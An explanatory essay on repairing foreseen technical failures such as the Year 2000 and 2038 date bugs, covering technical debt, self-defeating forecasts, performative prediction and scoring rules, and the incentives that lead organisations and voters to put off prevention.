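# Repairing a foreseen technical failure before it happens

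## What does it mean to repair a failure before it happens?

A computer program that stores the year 1999 as "99" will store 2000 as "00" and treat it as 1900 unless someone changes the program. If a reader borrows a library book on 31 December 1999 and returns it the next day, the program will calculate that the book was returned almost a century before it was borrowed. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide by the audit office of the US Congress, explained that programmers had dropped the first two digits to save storage space. The security researcher Ross Anderson recalled in *The Millennium Bug* (1999) that Cambridge University had pointed out the mistake to computer science students since the mid-1970s.

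The date error is a known but distant technical risk, meaning that engineers understand the defect, it has not yet caused harm, and there is still time to act. Most software bugs do not fit this definition because people learn of them only when something breaks. Earthquakes do not fit it either because, although geologists know where the danger lies, there is no machine defect to repair.

A similar date error is still to come. Unix and its descendants, which run many servers and household devices, count time in seconds from the start of 1970. Older versions store the count as a signed 32-bit number, whose maximum value is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. The count will reach that limit on 19 January 2038. TechSpot describes what follows as a reset to 1970, but if the number wraps round, it becomes negative and the machine's date changes to December 1901.

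### Technical debt

Faults like these often begin as reasonable ways to save resources. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes two-digit years as a sensible choice in the 1960s, when data was often stored on punched cards with 80 columns. Martyn Thomas led the accountancy firm Deloitte's Year 2000 consulting work, so he knew the subject well and had some stake in its reputation. The trouble came from keeping two-digit years after the need to save space had gone.

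Engineers use the term "technical debt" for the future work created by shortcuts and outdated parts left in a working system. The metaphor comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a short report on building financial software. Ward Cunningham wrote that releasing a first version of a program is like borrowing. It speeds up development, provided that the programmers soon rewrite the code. The rewrite repays the debt, and the interest is the time they lose until then to code that is not quite right.

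Researchers have since settled on a narrower meaning of technical debt. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (Wiese, 2026) adopts a definition that covers only design choices that make later changes more expensive or impossible. Wiese points out that, by this definition, debt in a program nobody will ever change again does no harm. A two-digit year does not fit this very well, because it fails on the same day whether or not anyone edits the program again. The broader sense is therefore more useful for foreseen failures.

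Debt of the broader kind is easy to find. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) identified the 11 US federal computer systems most in need of replacement. They were between 23 and 60 years old, and seven had known security weaknesses. The Environmental Protection Agency could remove the weaknesses in its system only by modernising it. The 24 largest agencies planned to spend about $83 billion in fiscal 2025, or 79 percent of their computing budgets, on running and maintaining existing systems, though GAO could not tell how much of that went to outdated technology.

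### Repair, prepare or wait

Repairing a failure before it happens, also called remediation, means removing its cause in advance. This requires spending money early to prevent harm that might never have happened. Much of the money goes to finding what needs repair. GAO warned in 1997 that a single government system could contain millions of lines of code, all of which someone had to examine for dates. A repair also disrupts working software. LWN reported that when developers of Debian, a free operating system built on Linux, discussed their repair for 2038, they knew that a lot of existing software, including some commercial games, would not run at all with the new time format.

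Contingency planning means preparing to limit the harm if the failure occurs despite the repair. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998), a second guide under the same title, set the goal of keeping each essential service at a "minimum acceptable level" while the computers were down. An agency might go back to paper, for instance, which meant hiring and training extra staff. GAO did not present this as a long-term solution. The fallback had to be ready before the failure, so work on one that took eight months to set up and test had to begin by the end of April 1999. Many companies had left contingency planning until last. With less than nine months to go, CIO's *Planning for the Worst* told them they could no longer wait for the repairs to finish before thinking about backups.

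Plans like these become unreliable when nobody uses them. The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, a study of the US Air Force's experience with the date error, found that units rarely reviewed their continuity plans and sometimes could not find them. Most amounted to going back to pen and paper.

Fix on failure is the policy of leaving a fault alone until it causes trouble and then repairing it. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that people deal with most software bugs this way. He would have reserved early repair for the few systems an organisation cannot do without even briefly, such as an aircraft's navigation computer. Waiting saves the cost of repairing faults that would never have caused trouble, but the owner accepts an interruption of unknown length when one does, and assumes that somebody will be free to repair it. That assumption is weakest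 when many systems fail on the same day, which Thomas thought set the date error apart from ordinary bugs. Quiggin also observed that a manager who waited risked a lawsuit if a system failed, while one who repaired everything could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong at New Year.

An organisation can choose different policies for different equipment. Anderson helped survey the equipment of Cambridge University, which had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges. Most of the faulty machines were personal computers that only needed their date reset by hand in January. A 24-hour heart recorder would stamp the wrong date on its tape, but this did not matter because doctors read the tape straight away and filed only their report. Large medical scanners needed corrected software from their makers, and the university had to replace several instruments that measure radioactivity.

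Anderson concluded that none of the faults found so far would have seriously hurt the university if it had ignored them until January. He wrote that three weeks before the date, so his conclusion was a judgement about equipment he had seen, not yet a result. He noted that a university can also send its students home and teach the term later, an option that a bank or a power company lacks. GAO's 1997 advice to federal agencies allowed for such differences. Agencies were to first convert or replace the systems their main work depended on, then those that supported important functions, and could leave marginal ones until later.

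### Six questions to ask of any case

How much early repair makes sense, and how likely anyone is to do it, depends on the fault. Six questions cover most of the relevant facts.

Some foreseen failures have a known date and others don't. A website's security certificate expires at a time written in the certificate, whereas a hard disk will fail on a day its owner can't look up. A known date can still mislead, because programs that calculate with future dates fail before it. At the bank where Anderson worked in the 1980s, the new accounting software was going to fail on 180-day deposits 180 days before the millennium, then on 90-day deposits, and last on current accounts.

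A foreseen failure may or may not have a known repair. For the 2038 error, the usual repair is to count the seconds in a 64-bit number, which has room for billions of years. *A Practical Approach to the Year 2038 Problem for 32-bit Embedded Systems*, by Oe, Matsushita and Inoue, describes a successful modification of an older embedded system, the type that runs inside other equipment. But if a heating controller's maker has closed and its source code has been lost, the owner can only buy another, even if everyone understands the fault.

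If a fault lies in how a machine handles dates, engineers can set its clock forward to reveal the fault early, then do so again to test the repair. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at its assembly plant in Sterling Heights, Michigan, in mid-1997, the security system shut down, nobody could get in or out, and the time clocks that recorded working hours failed, according to the company's chairman, whom Thomas quotes. An emergency generator is harder to test properly, because switching off the mains for an hour shows only that the generator starts. During a six-week power cut in Auckland, businesses that relied on generators typically wore out several, according to Anderson.

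A repair can benefit people other than those who pay for it. A phone maker pays to write a security update for an old model, but the benefit goes to people who have already bought the phone, and they bear the loss if the maker does nothing. Insurance can sometimes spread such a loss, but before 2000 insurers excluded date failures from their policies, as Chris Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald. Some owners cannot afford the repair. *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in January 1999, noted that poor countries, unlike rich ones, could not hire experts to read through millions of lines of code.

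An outside inspector, rather than the owner, usually certifies a lift's cables. Company auditors played a similar part in the Year 2000 effort. Thomas says that by 1997 most audit firms had warned their clients that, before approving the accounts, they would want proof that essential systems could handle the date. Checks also catch unnecessary repairs. At Cambridge, one department proposed to replace a model of computer when another department with the same model planned only to reset the date, and a third asked for a new microwave oven for its staff room.

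Delaying a repair can make it unnecessary or cheaper. Someone who plans to scrap a car next spring has good reason not to replace its timing belt now. Thomas reports that Year 2000 repairs cost an estimated one to two dollars per line of code in 1996, and that automated tools eventually reduced this to a few cents.

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) restates the usual view that a system becomes more expensive to change the longer its technical debt goes unaddressed. This can be true even if each repair gets cheaper with time, because the number of things to repair may grow. Corbet (2017), in *2038*, pointed out that some of the equipment then going into service would still be running at the 2038 deadline. Each year that manufacturers keep selling equipment with the fault adds to the repairs needed.

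The people who gain from delay may not be the ones who pay for it, either. In 1986 Anderson's manager warned the bank that its new accounting software, due for completion in 1990, would be useful for at most four years before the bank had to start tearing it out. The board had already approved the plan, and his superiors would not listen to objections. He resigned in February 1987. The bank later spent a fortune on the repair.

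### When one repair is not enough

An owner can repair every system in the building and still suffer the failure, because few systems work alone. The 2038 repair shows this even within one computer. Programs share libraries, which are pieces of code that do common jobs. If a library starts passing the time as a 64-bit number to a program built for 32 bits, the program misreads it. Both have to change together, along with anything else that exchanges times with them. The Linux developer Arnd Bergmann scanned Debian's libraries and found that about a third would need rebuilding, LWN reported. The work touched more than 1,200 library packages, according to Phoronix's *Debian 64-bit time_t Transition Underway For Addressing Y2038 Problem On 32-bit Systems*.

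Organisations depend on each other in much the same way, except that no one can rebuild them all at once. Heathrow told Thomas that it would have to close the airport if its lifts failed. Before the date, he had warned that air traffic over Europe depended on more than two hundred systems besides air traffic control, including fuel pipelines, baggage handling and customs clearance. According to GAO's 1998 guide, "one weak link in the chain of critical dependencies" could undo the most successful repair programme. Looking back in 2017, Thomas thought that people had overestimated how tightly systems depended on one another, and that spare capacity in supply chains would have absorbed some failures.

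Suppliers' assurances have limited value. QLogic, a hardware maker, told customers that its products would handle the date correctly only if the rest of the customer's computer system did too. The National Academies quote that statement and describe a two-day test at Keesler Air Force Base in Mississippi in which systems labelled as compliant still produced date errors. GAO told agencies to contact every outside body with which they exchanged data, install filters against bad incoming dates, and plan for receiving no data at all. Contingency planning is worthwhile even for an owner whose own repairs are complete, because the owner cannot repair systems that belong to others.

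The cases in the following sections differ on the six questions. The Year 2000 error is the most favourable case because it had a fixed date and a known repair that engineers could test by setting a computer's clock forward. Quantum computers may one day break the encryption that now protects most communications. A repair exists, but nobody knows when that day might come. The ozone treaty had to settle who pays, because one country's chemicals damage a layer of the atmosphere that protects every country. In Texas, owners of power plants knew that severe cold could stop their equipment, but they saved money in each mild winter by leaving it unprotected. AI systems that search for software flaws have put repairers in a race to fix each flaw before an attacker finds it. With catastrophic risk from AI itself, researchers disagree about the date, what would count as a repair, and whether any test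 beforehand could show that the repair works.

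## Does foreseeing a disaster change how likely it is?

A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that becomes false because people act on it. If a consultant tells a power company that its computers will probably fail at New Year, and the company repairs them in time, the power stays on and the consultant appears to have been wrong. The American sociologist Robert Merton discussed such predictions in general terms in a 1936 essay. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he called them "suicidal" prophecies, but only in a footnote, because his subject was the opposite case, in which people make a false belief true by acting on it. His example was a sound bank that collapses in 1932 after depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and queue to withdraw their money.

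Merton thought this effect occurred only in human affairs, since astronomers who predict the return of Halley's comet do not alter its orbit. Forecasting a technical failure likewise doesn't change how a program will handle a two-digit year, but it can lead people to repair some of those programs before the date arrives.

### Can a published forecast still come true?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast could not be reliable, because people would respond to it and so change the outcome. In 1954, three researchers showed that a public prediction can sometimes change the outcome and still match it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered price forecasts and distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may. Herbert Simon considered election polls, which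 can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses a drawing to explain why a forecast can come true even when publishing it affects the outcome. In a square, the horizontal position is the forecast, from 0 to 1, and the height is the outcome that follows when someone publishes that forecast. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must meet this diagonal, and the forecast at that point comes true after publication. The argument requires the outcome to stay within fixed limits and to change continuously with the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome.

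This proves that a correct forecast exists, but finding it is much harder. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know the whole response, including how far people will believe the forecast, since each degree of belief has its own correct forecast.

Later economists disagreed about how often a correct public prediction exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct one may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that even when a prediction defeats itself, at least one correct forecast usually exists in principle.

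### The arithmetic of a warning

A simple formula applies the same reasoning to a disaster that people can prevent. Let q be the chance of disaster if nobody acts. Let e be the effectiveness of the repair, meaning the fraction of the risk that a complete repair removes. Let r(p) be the share of the repair that people carry out when a forecaster announces a chance of p. After the announcement, the true chance is q(1 − e·r(p)), so the forecast is correct only if

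p = q(1 − e·r(p)).

Suppose that q is 0.6, that a complete repair removes 90 percent of the risk, and that the share of the repair people do equals the forecast, so r(p) = p. If a forecaster announces the original chance of 0.6, people do 60 percent of the repair, which lowers the true chance to 0.6 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.6), or 0.276. The forecast was an honest estimate when it was made, but because publishing it prompted repairs, it is now more than twice the true chance.

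A forecast p stays accurate after people respond to it if p = 0.6 − 0.54p, which gives p = 0.6 ÷ 1.54, or about 0.39. If people respond only half as strongly as the forecaster expected, announcing 0.39 leaves the true chance at about 0.49, and the correct forecast would have been 0.47.

A forecast of 0.39 is accurate but less useful than a forecast of 0.6, because announcing 0.39 leaves a 39 percent chance of disaster, while announcing 0.6 leaves less than 28 percent. The figure of 0.39 also assumes that other people have already reacted to it, so an owner could misread it as the danger of doing nothing, which is still 0.6. Announcing 1 would lower the true chance further, to 0.06, but only for as long as people went on believing forecasts from that source.

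### When everyone acts at the same point

The gradual response in this example could arise if each owner has a private threshold and repairs only when the forecast reaches it. If those thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 40 percent of owners repair at a forecast of 0.4, and r(p) equals p.

Suppose instead that everyone has the same threshold and acts only if the forecast is at least 0.3. This might happen if one ministry controls the money for all the repairs and releases it only when the forecast reaches that level. The true chance of disaster is then 0.6 if the forecast is below 0.3, because nothing is repaired, and 0.06 if it is 0.3 or above, because everything is.

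| Announced chance | True chance if repair grows with the forecast | True chance if everyone acts at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

No published forecast is accurate in the right-hand column. The response jumps at a forecast of 0.3, so the pencil line skips the diagonal, where the forecast would equal the resulting probability. The most accurate forecast possible is 0.3, which is off by 0.24.

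Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give an example with the same structure in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. In their simplified epidemic, policymakers impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. Distancing prevents the cases, and without it they occur, so every forecast is wrong. Some writers call this the prophet's dilemma.

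### Performative prediction

Computer scientists now study these effects under the name "performative prediction", meaning predictions that influence the thing they predict. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues founded the field in 2020. Perdomo and colleagues dropped the usual assumption in machine learning that the data stay the same whatever model a company uses. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the result as a cycle in which engineers fit a model to data and its use then changes the data. For instance, a traffic app may fill a road with cars by predicting that it will be clear.

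Their framework distinguishes two standards that are the same when predictions don't affect outcomes. A prediction is performatively stable if it is still the best prediction for the outcomes that follow it. In the gradual example, 0.39 is stable. A prediction is performatively optimal if it has the smallest average error of all possible predictions, with each one's error measured after the reaction to it.

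The optimal forecast depends on how one measures error. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a disaster counted as 1 and its absence as 0, so lower scores are better. The optimal forecast by this measure is about 0.42 in the gradual example, although announcing it makes the true chance about 0.37. The forecaster gains by overstating the danger a little, because the extra repair this prompts makes the outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call improving the score by changing the outcome "steering", and distinguish it from learning how the world works.

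A forecaster can reach a stable prediction by publishing a forecast, observing what happens and revising it, provided that the response to each forecast is weak enough. In the gradual example, successive forecasts would be 0.6, 0.28, 0.45, 0.36 and 0.41, and would settle at 0.39. Each round removes 46 percent of the remaining error. If everyone acts once the forecast reaches 0.3, the forecasts alternate between 0.6 and 0.06 forever.

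This procedure suits an event that recurs, such as rush-hour traffic. When a failure can happen only once, the forecaster has no earlier outcomes to use in revising the forecast, and owners who have repaired their computers do not undo the work when the forecast falls. Much of the research also concerns models that make separate predictions about large numbers of people, which provide plenty of data. The research therefore helps explain why a warning and its outcome differ, but it is less useful for choosing the number to announce before a single date.

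One way round the impossibility in the threshold example is to choose among forecasts at random. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who does this can match outcomes on average, even if the response jumps. For example, across many separate possible disasters of the same type, a forecaster might announce 0.29 in about 44 percent of cases and 0.30 in the rest. Disaster strikes in about 30 percent of cases overall, so the forecasts look very accurate. Yet the true chance is 0.6 whenever the forecaster announces 0.29 and 0.06 whenever the forecaster announces 0.30. Perdomo also showed that forecasts can pass such tests while explaining none of the variation in what happens, so an owner deciding whether to repair would learn almost nothing from them.

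Low error is also the wrong aim for a forecast meant to prevent what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a doctor who predicts an illness in order to prevent it, and so does not want the prediction to come true.

### Warnings that raise the risk or change nothing

A warning can also increase the danger, as in Merton's bank. If officials warn of a fuel shortage, drivers may rush to fill their tanks and empty the filling stations. The formula covers this case if e is negative. Suppose the chance of a shortage is 0.2 without an announcement and would triple if everyone hoarded fuel, so e is −2. With r(p) = p, announcing 0.2 raises the true chance to 0.28, and only a forecast of one third matches the chance that results from announcing it.

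Several forecasts of the same event may be accurate when people copy each other. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper that publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run. In the example, publishing a forecast of 0.1 makes the chance of a run 0.1. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 would also be accurate if published, but depositors would much prefer 0.1.

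Palacio-Vera traces the difference between these cases to how people respond to each other. People he calls "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy. "Trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Owners of faulty equipment may do either. A company that expects its competitors' repairs to keep the wider network running may skip its own to save money. A company whose repair is useless unless its suppliers also repair their systems has reason to wait until it sees them start. For this second kind of company, credible news that others have begun work may achieve more than a warning about the fault.

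A public warning about a software flaw reaches attackers as well as owners. It may not lower the risk if attackers exploit the flaw before owners fix it, so researchers often keep a flaw private until a repair is ready. Some people similarly argue that warnings about AI have encouraged companies to build it faster.

Other warnings have no effect, so r(p) is zero, the chance stays at 0.6, and a forecaster who announced 0.6 was right. Anderson's manager, whose bank ignored his warning about its accounting software, was right in this way. Forecasters who persuade people to act can unfairly look like alarmists compared with those who were ignored, whose forecasts stay accurate.

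### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is the mistake of concluding that preparations were unnecessary because the disaster they prevented did not happen. Bayes' rule, which revises a belief according to how likely the evidence was under each possible explanation, shows how much the absence of a disaster should change someone's mind about whether the preparations were needed.

Suppose that before the date someone gives even odds that the danger is real. If it is real, the earlier figures apply, and the chance of disaster is 0.6 with no repair and 0.06 after a complete one. If it is not real, nothing will happen in either case. Owners then complete the repair and the date passes quietly. The chance of that quiet was 0.94 if the danger was real and 1 if it was not. The revised probability that the danger was real is

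(0.5 × 0.94) ÷ (0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.48.

The quiet outcome barely lowers the belief that the danger was real, from 50 percent to about 48 percent. If nobody had repaired anything, a real danger would have had only a 0.4 chance of passing quietly, and the same calculation would give 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29 percent.

People who say that a quiet New Year proved the warnings false are therefore treating the 48 percent case as if it were the 29 percent case, or something stronger. People who cite the quiet as proof that the repair saved them are also wrong, because the quiet slightly lowered the probability that the danger was real. To show that the repair prevented a disaster, they need other evidence that the danger was real.

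Unrepaired systems provide the best evidence of whether the danger was real. With these numbers, one unrepaired system that runs without failing provides as much evidence as about 15 independent repaired systems that do the same. If three independent unrepaired systems all ran without failing, the probability that the danger was real would fall to 6 percent. A single failure caused by the fault would show that the danger was real, because the example assumes that the fault causes failures only if the danger is real. This is why the experience of countries that did little before 2000 matters so much to the argument over the year 2000 repairs.

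Evidence from unrepaired systems has two limits. Many of these systems run the same software, so a hundred machines without failures may amount to only a few independent observations. Owners also tend to leave unrepaired the equipment they can most easily do without, such as Cambridge University's personal computers. If those machines kept working, that would be weak evidence about what might have happened to an unrepaired bank.

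The paradox can make the next warning less effective. If people decide that the last forecaster exaggerated, they will repair less at any announced level of risk. A forecaster who does not allow for this will announce too low a risk, as in the example where people responded half as strongly as expected.

### How should a forecaster be scored?

The usual way to reward forecasters for honesty is a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. This is a payment formula under which they expect to earn most by reporting what they really believe. The standard theory assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild mathematical conditions, when the forecast can affect the event, the best-scoring forecast is almost never one that comes true. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common.

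In their bank example, a newspaper forecaster scored by the Brier rule does best by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast makes the chance of a run about 95 percent, so the forecaster is nearly always right. Announcing a chance of 3 percent would keep the true chance near 8 percent, but the forecaster would score slightly worse. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids the problem.

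Boeken and colleagues recommend another remedy, conditional forecasts, which give the chance of the outcome under each possible response. Climate scientists already do this when they project temperatures for different levels of pollution. In the repair example, the forecaster would announce a 0.6 chance of disaster if nobody repairs and a 0.06 chance if everybody does. Both numbers remain correct after publication, whether people respond gradually or all at once, as long as the announcement affects the disaster only through the repair. Owners can also see from them how much difference a repair would make, which is what they need to know.

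A forecaster who gives conditional forecasts can still gain by lying, because only the forecast for the response the owner chooses can be scored. Suppose an owner will repair only if the forecaster puts the chance of failure without repair above 0.7. If the forecaster honestly says 0.6, the owner does nothing, and the expected Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). If the forecaster dishonestly says 0.8, the owner repairs, and the forecaster is scored on the forecast for repaired systems, an honest 0.06. The expected score is then about 0.06, and nobody finds out that the 0.8 was false. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules cannot in general prevent this manipulation. They suggest tying part of the forecaster's reward to how well the decision turns out for the owner, which in this example would make the forecaster share the cost of an unnecessary repair. They also suggest,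 as an alternative, scoring the forecast against an estimate of the true probability instead of a single outcome, but such an estimate is hard to obtain for an event that happens once.

For some technical faults, engineers can check the forecast for unrepaired systems more directly by keeping an unrepaired copy of each system and testing it with the clock set forward. If a forecaster said that 60 percent of the systems would fail without repair, and 12 of 20 unrepaired copies fail, the result supports the forecast even if the real date passes without trouble. The test would not show whether those failures would have amounted to a disaster, since that also depends on how quickly people could have fixed the failed systems and how many other systems relied on them.

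## Why do organisations put off repairs they know they need?

Organisations sometimes have good reason to put off a repair. Suppose a company must repair a program before a fixed date five years away, and the work will cost 100 whenever it is done. If the company's money earns 5 percent a year, it needs to set aside only about 78 today to pay for a repair in year five. If there is also a 30 percent chance that it will scrap the program before then, the expected cost falls to about 55. Waiting would cost even less if the price of the work fell, as it did when automated tools were introduced for Year 2000 repairs.

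These savings are real only if the fault can't do harm in the meantime, programmers will be free in year five, and the plan to scrap the program is firm. The oldest of the federal systems that GAO singled out in 2025 for replacement had been in use for 60 years. A manager with a good reason to wait can usually name what will end the wait, such as a delivery date for the new system.

### Leaving the loss to someone else

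Delay is harder to justify when the reason for it is that the manager who decides will probably have left before the failure. Suppose a repair costs 18 now and prevents a certain loss of 100 in eight years, so it is well worth making for the company. A manager with a 20 percent chance of leaving each year has only about a 17 percent chance of still being there in year eight. If the manager cares only about losses that occur before they leave, the loss of 100 counts as about 17, which is less than the repair costs.

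Budget rules can have the same effect on people who stay. *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (Bazerman, 2006) describes a leading American university that renovated its buildings without choosing the products that would have cost least in the long run, because its construction budget put low initial prices ahead of later energy bills. The university passed up returns that its finance office would have been delighted to earn on the endowment. Harvard, where Bazerman teaches, set up a central fund to pay for worthwhile projects that its colleges might otherwise reject because of short-term budgets.

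Bazerman also blames common errors of judgement. People tend to expect a better future for themselves than the evidence supports. Many would take $20,000 today over $24,000 in a year, even though waiting would earn them 20 percent. When several parties have caused a problem, each honestly thinks its fair share of the cost is smaller than an independent adviser would say.

People also mind harm they cause by acting more than harm they allow by doing nothing. The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked participants about a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine whose side effects would kill fewer. Many participants would not accept even one death from the vaccine. A manager who orders changes to a working computer system faces a milder version of this choice, because the repair may cause a breakdown. This research mostly concerns individuals, and a company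 has accountants who can correct a bad calculation, although the university's renovation suggests that they don't always get the chance to do so.

An owner who makes none of these mistakes may still delay if other people bear part of the loss. If a power plant in Texas stops in a freeze, its customers can lose their heating while the owner loses only sales. The owner has little financial reason to prevent the customers' loss.

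### The interdependent security game

The problem is more complicated when each organisation's fault can harm the other. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) begins with airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline that screens every bag it checks in can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 had started in Malta and reached the plane by transfer.

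The same reasoning applies to two firms whose computers exchange data. Suppose a repair costs 18 and a failure costs 100. An unrepaired firm has a 0.2 chance of failing because of its own fault, and a 0.2 chance of bringing down the other firm. A repaired firm can't fail because of its own fault or harm the other firm, but the other firm's fault can still bring it down. Two failures in the same firm do no more damage than one. The table gives the expected cost to one firm.

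| This firm's choice | If the other firm repairs | If the other firm does not repair |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 18 | 18 + 20 = 38 |
| Do not repair | 20 | 20 + 16 = 36 |

If the other firm repairs, this firm should repair too, because 18 is less than 20. If the other firm does not, this firm does better by leaving its own fault alone, because 36 is less than 38. A repair is worth less in that case because the other firm's fault may make this firm fail anyway. The 16 in the bottom row is the 0.2 chance that the other firm's fault strikes, times the 0.8 chance that this firm has not already failed by itself, times the loss of 100.

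The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where neither firm can gain by changing its choice alone. Either both repair and pay 18 each, or neither does and each has an expected cost of 36. The firms can remain in the worse outcome even though both know that it costs them twice as much.

What a firm does depends on what it expects the other firm to do. With these figures, repairing is cheaper than waiting only if the firm thinks the other is more likely than not to repair. A firm can therefore understand the fault perfectly and still do nothing, because it doubts that the other will repair.

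In a larger network, a firm needs much more confidence that the others will repair before its own repair is worthwhile. Kunreuther and Heal also considered computer viruses, where one infected machine can infect all the others. Suppose ten firms are linked in this way, with the same costs and chances as before. If none of the other nine has repaired, a repair that costs 18 is worth only about 2.7 to the tenth. If just one of the nine has not repaired, the repair is worth 16, which is still too little. If each of the nine decides independently, the tenth should repair only if it thinks each has at least a 94 percent chance of repairing.

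The incentive to screen baggage weakens less when other airlines don't screen, because a bomb can destroy only one plane. As the number of airlines grows, each becomes less likely to receive any particular bag. With the same figures, screening would still be worth about 16.4 to an airline in a very large group where nobody else screened. The incentive to repair a computer fault therefore depends on whether the fault can spread to other systems or can do damage only once.

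Not all shared risks lead firms to copy each other. When enough people are vaccinated against influenza, the rest have less reason to get vaccinated, so some free-ride on the protection that others provide.

The basic game assumes identical firms that know all the figures and choose once, without talking to each other, though real firms could talk. The game proves that careful firms can leave a shared fault unrepaired for good financial reasons, but it can't show how often they do.

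### What a deadline, mandate or promise changes

If one of the two firms commits itself to repair, for example by signing a contract with a penalty, the other firm chooses between 18 and 20, so it repairs too. The first firm loses nothing by going first, as long as the other understands the commitment. An announcement the firm can quietly drop is less useful, because it helps only if it raises the other firm's confidence above one half.

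A shared deadline can do the same for many firms at once. Without one, a firm that sees its neighbour making no repairs can't tell whether the neighbour will start later or never. The deadline still needs consequences for firms that miss it. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and let them refuse transfers from airlines that don't. In the two-firm example, repair would become a firm's cheaper choice, whatever the other firm did, if leaving its fault alone lost it just over 2 in business.

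A fine works the same way. If the government fines each unrepaired firm 3, doing nothing costs a firm 39 when the other firm also does nothing and 23 when the other firm repairs. Repairing costs 38 and 18 in the same two cases, so both firms repair and neither pays the fine. The fine can be small because it only has to exceed the 2 that a firm saves by doing nothing when the other firm does nothing too. But if an inspector catches only one offender in ten, the fine must exceed 20. In the ten-firm network, it would have to exceed 15 even if every offender were caught.

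The government could instead pay one firm a subsidy of 3, which lowers the cost of its repair to 15. That firm will then repair regardless of what the other does, which leads the other to repair without a subsidy. In a later paper, *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, Heal and Kunreuther studied the smallest group whose repairs will lead everyone else to repair, and showed that it is also the cheapest group to persuade. In the ten-firm example, that group would have to include nine firms.

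Legal liability would be stronger than either measure. If each firm had to pay for the damage its fault did to the other, leaving the fault unrepaired would cost it at least 36, while repairing it would cost 18. But someone would have to prove where the damage began, and Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the Lockerbie bomb. An insurer that covered only one of the firms would save 16 in expected claims if that firm made the repair and the other did not, so it could not offer a discount large enough to pay for the work. An insurer covering both could require both to repair.

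Promises are not enough when the repair is more expensive. If it costs 25, each firm would rather leave its fault alone even if it were sure the other would repair, because its expected loss would be only 20. Yet both would be better off paying 25 than facing an expected loss of 36. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off. A fine for not repairing would have to be more than 9 to make repair the better choice for each firm whatever the other does.

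### Do voters reward prevention?

Governments can impose deadlines and fines, but the politicians who run them need to win elections. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for natural disasters or for providing relief afterwards. They combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness spending included flood defences and emergency planning.

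Healy and Malhotra compared changes in each county's vote for the president's party with changes in relief and preparedness spending there. They adjusted for national swings, the amount of damage and the party's previous result in the county. A rise in relief from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party. They estimated that an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect and, given the margin of error, any reward for it was at most about 15 percent as strong as the reward for relief.

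Voters seem to have ignored a good investment in disaster preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage over the next four-year election cycle, with a statistical uncertainty range of roughly $1.60 to $13. They put the total benefit at about $15, assuming that the protection loses 6 percent of its value each year and that money earns 4 percent interest. Both figures are averages for past projects, and the next project would probably achieve less because governments tend to do the most urgent ones first. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

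Short memories do not explain very well why voters reward relief spending but not preparedness. Voters responded about as strongly to spending over three years as to spending in the last year before the election. They also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one president's term, when it should have been clearer who deserved the credit. Relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, and collective relief, such as money to clear debris, had no effect. Preparedness spending mostly benefits whole communities, and only 0.4 percent of it went to individuals, which is too little to tell whether voters would reward preparedness that they received personally.

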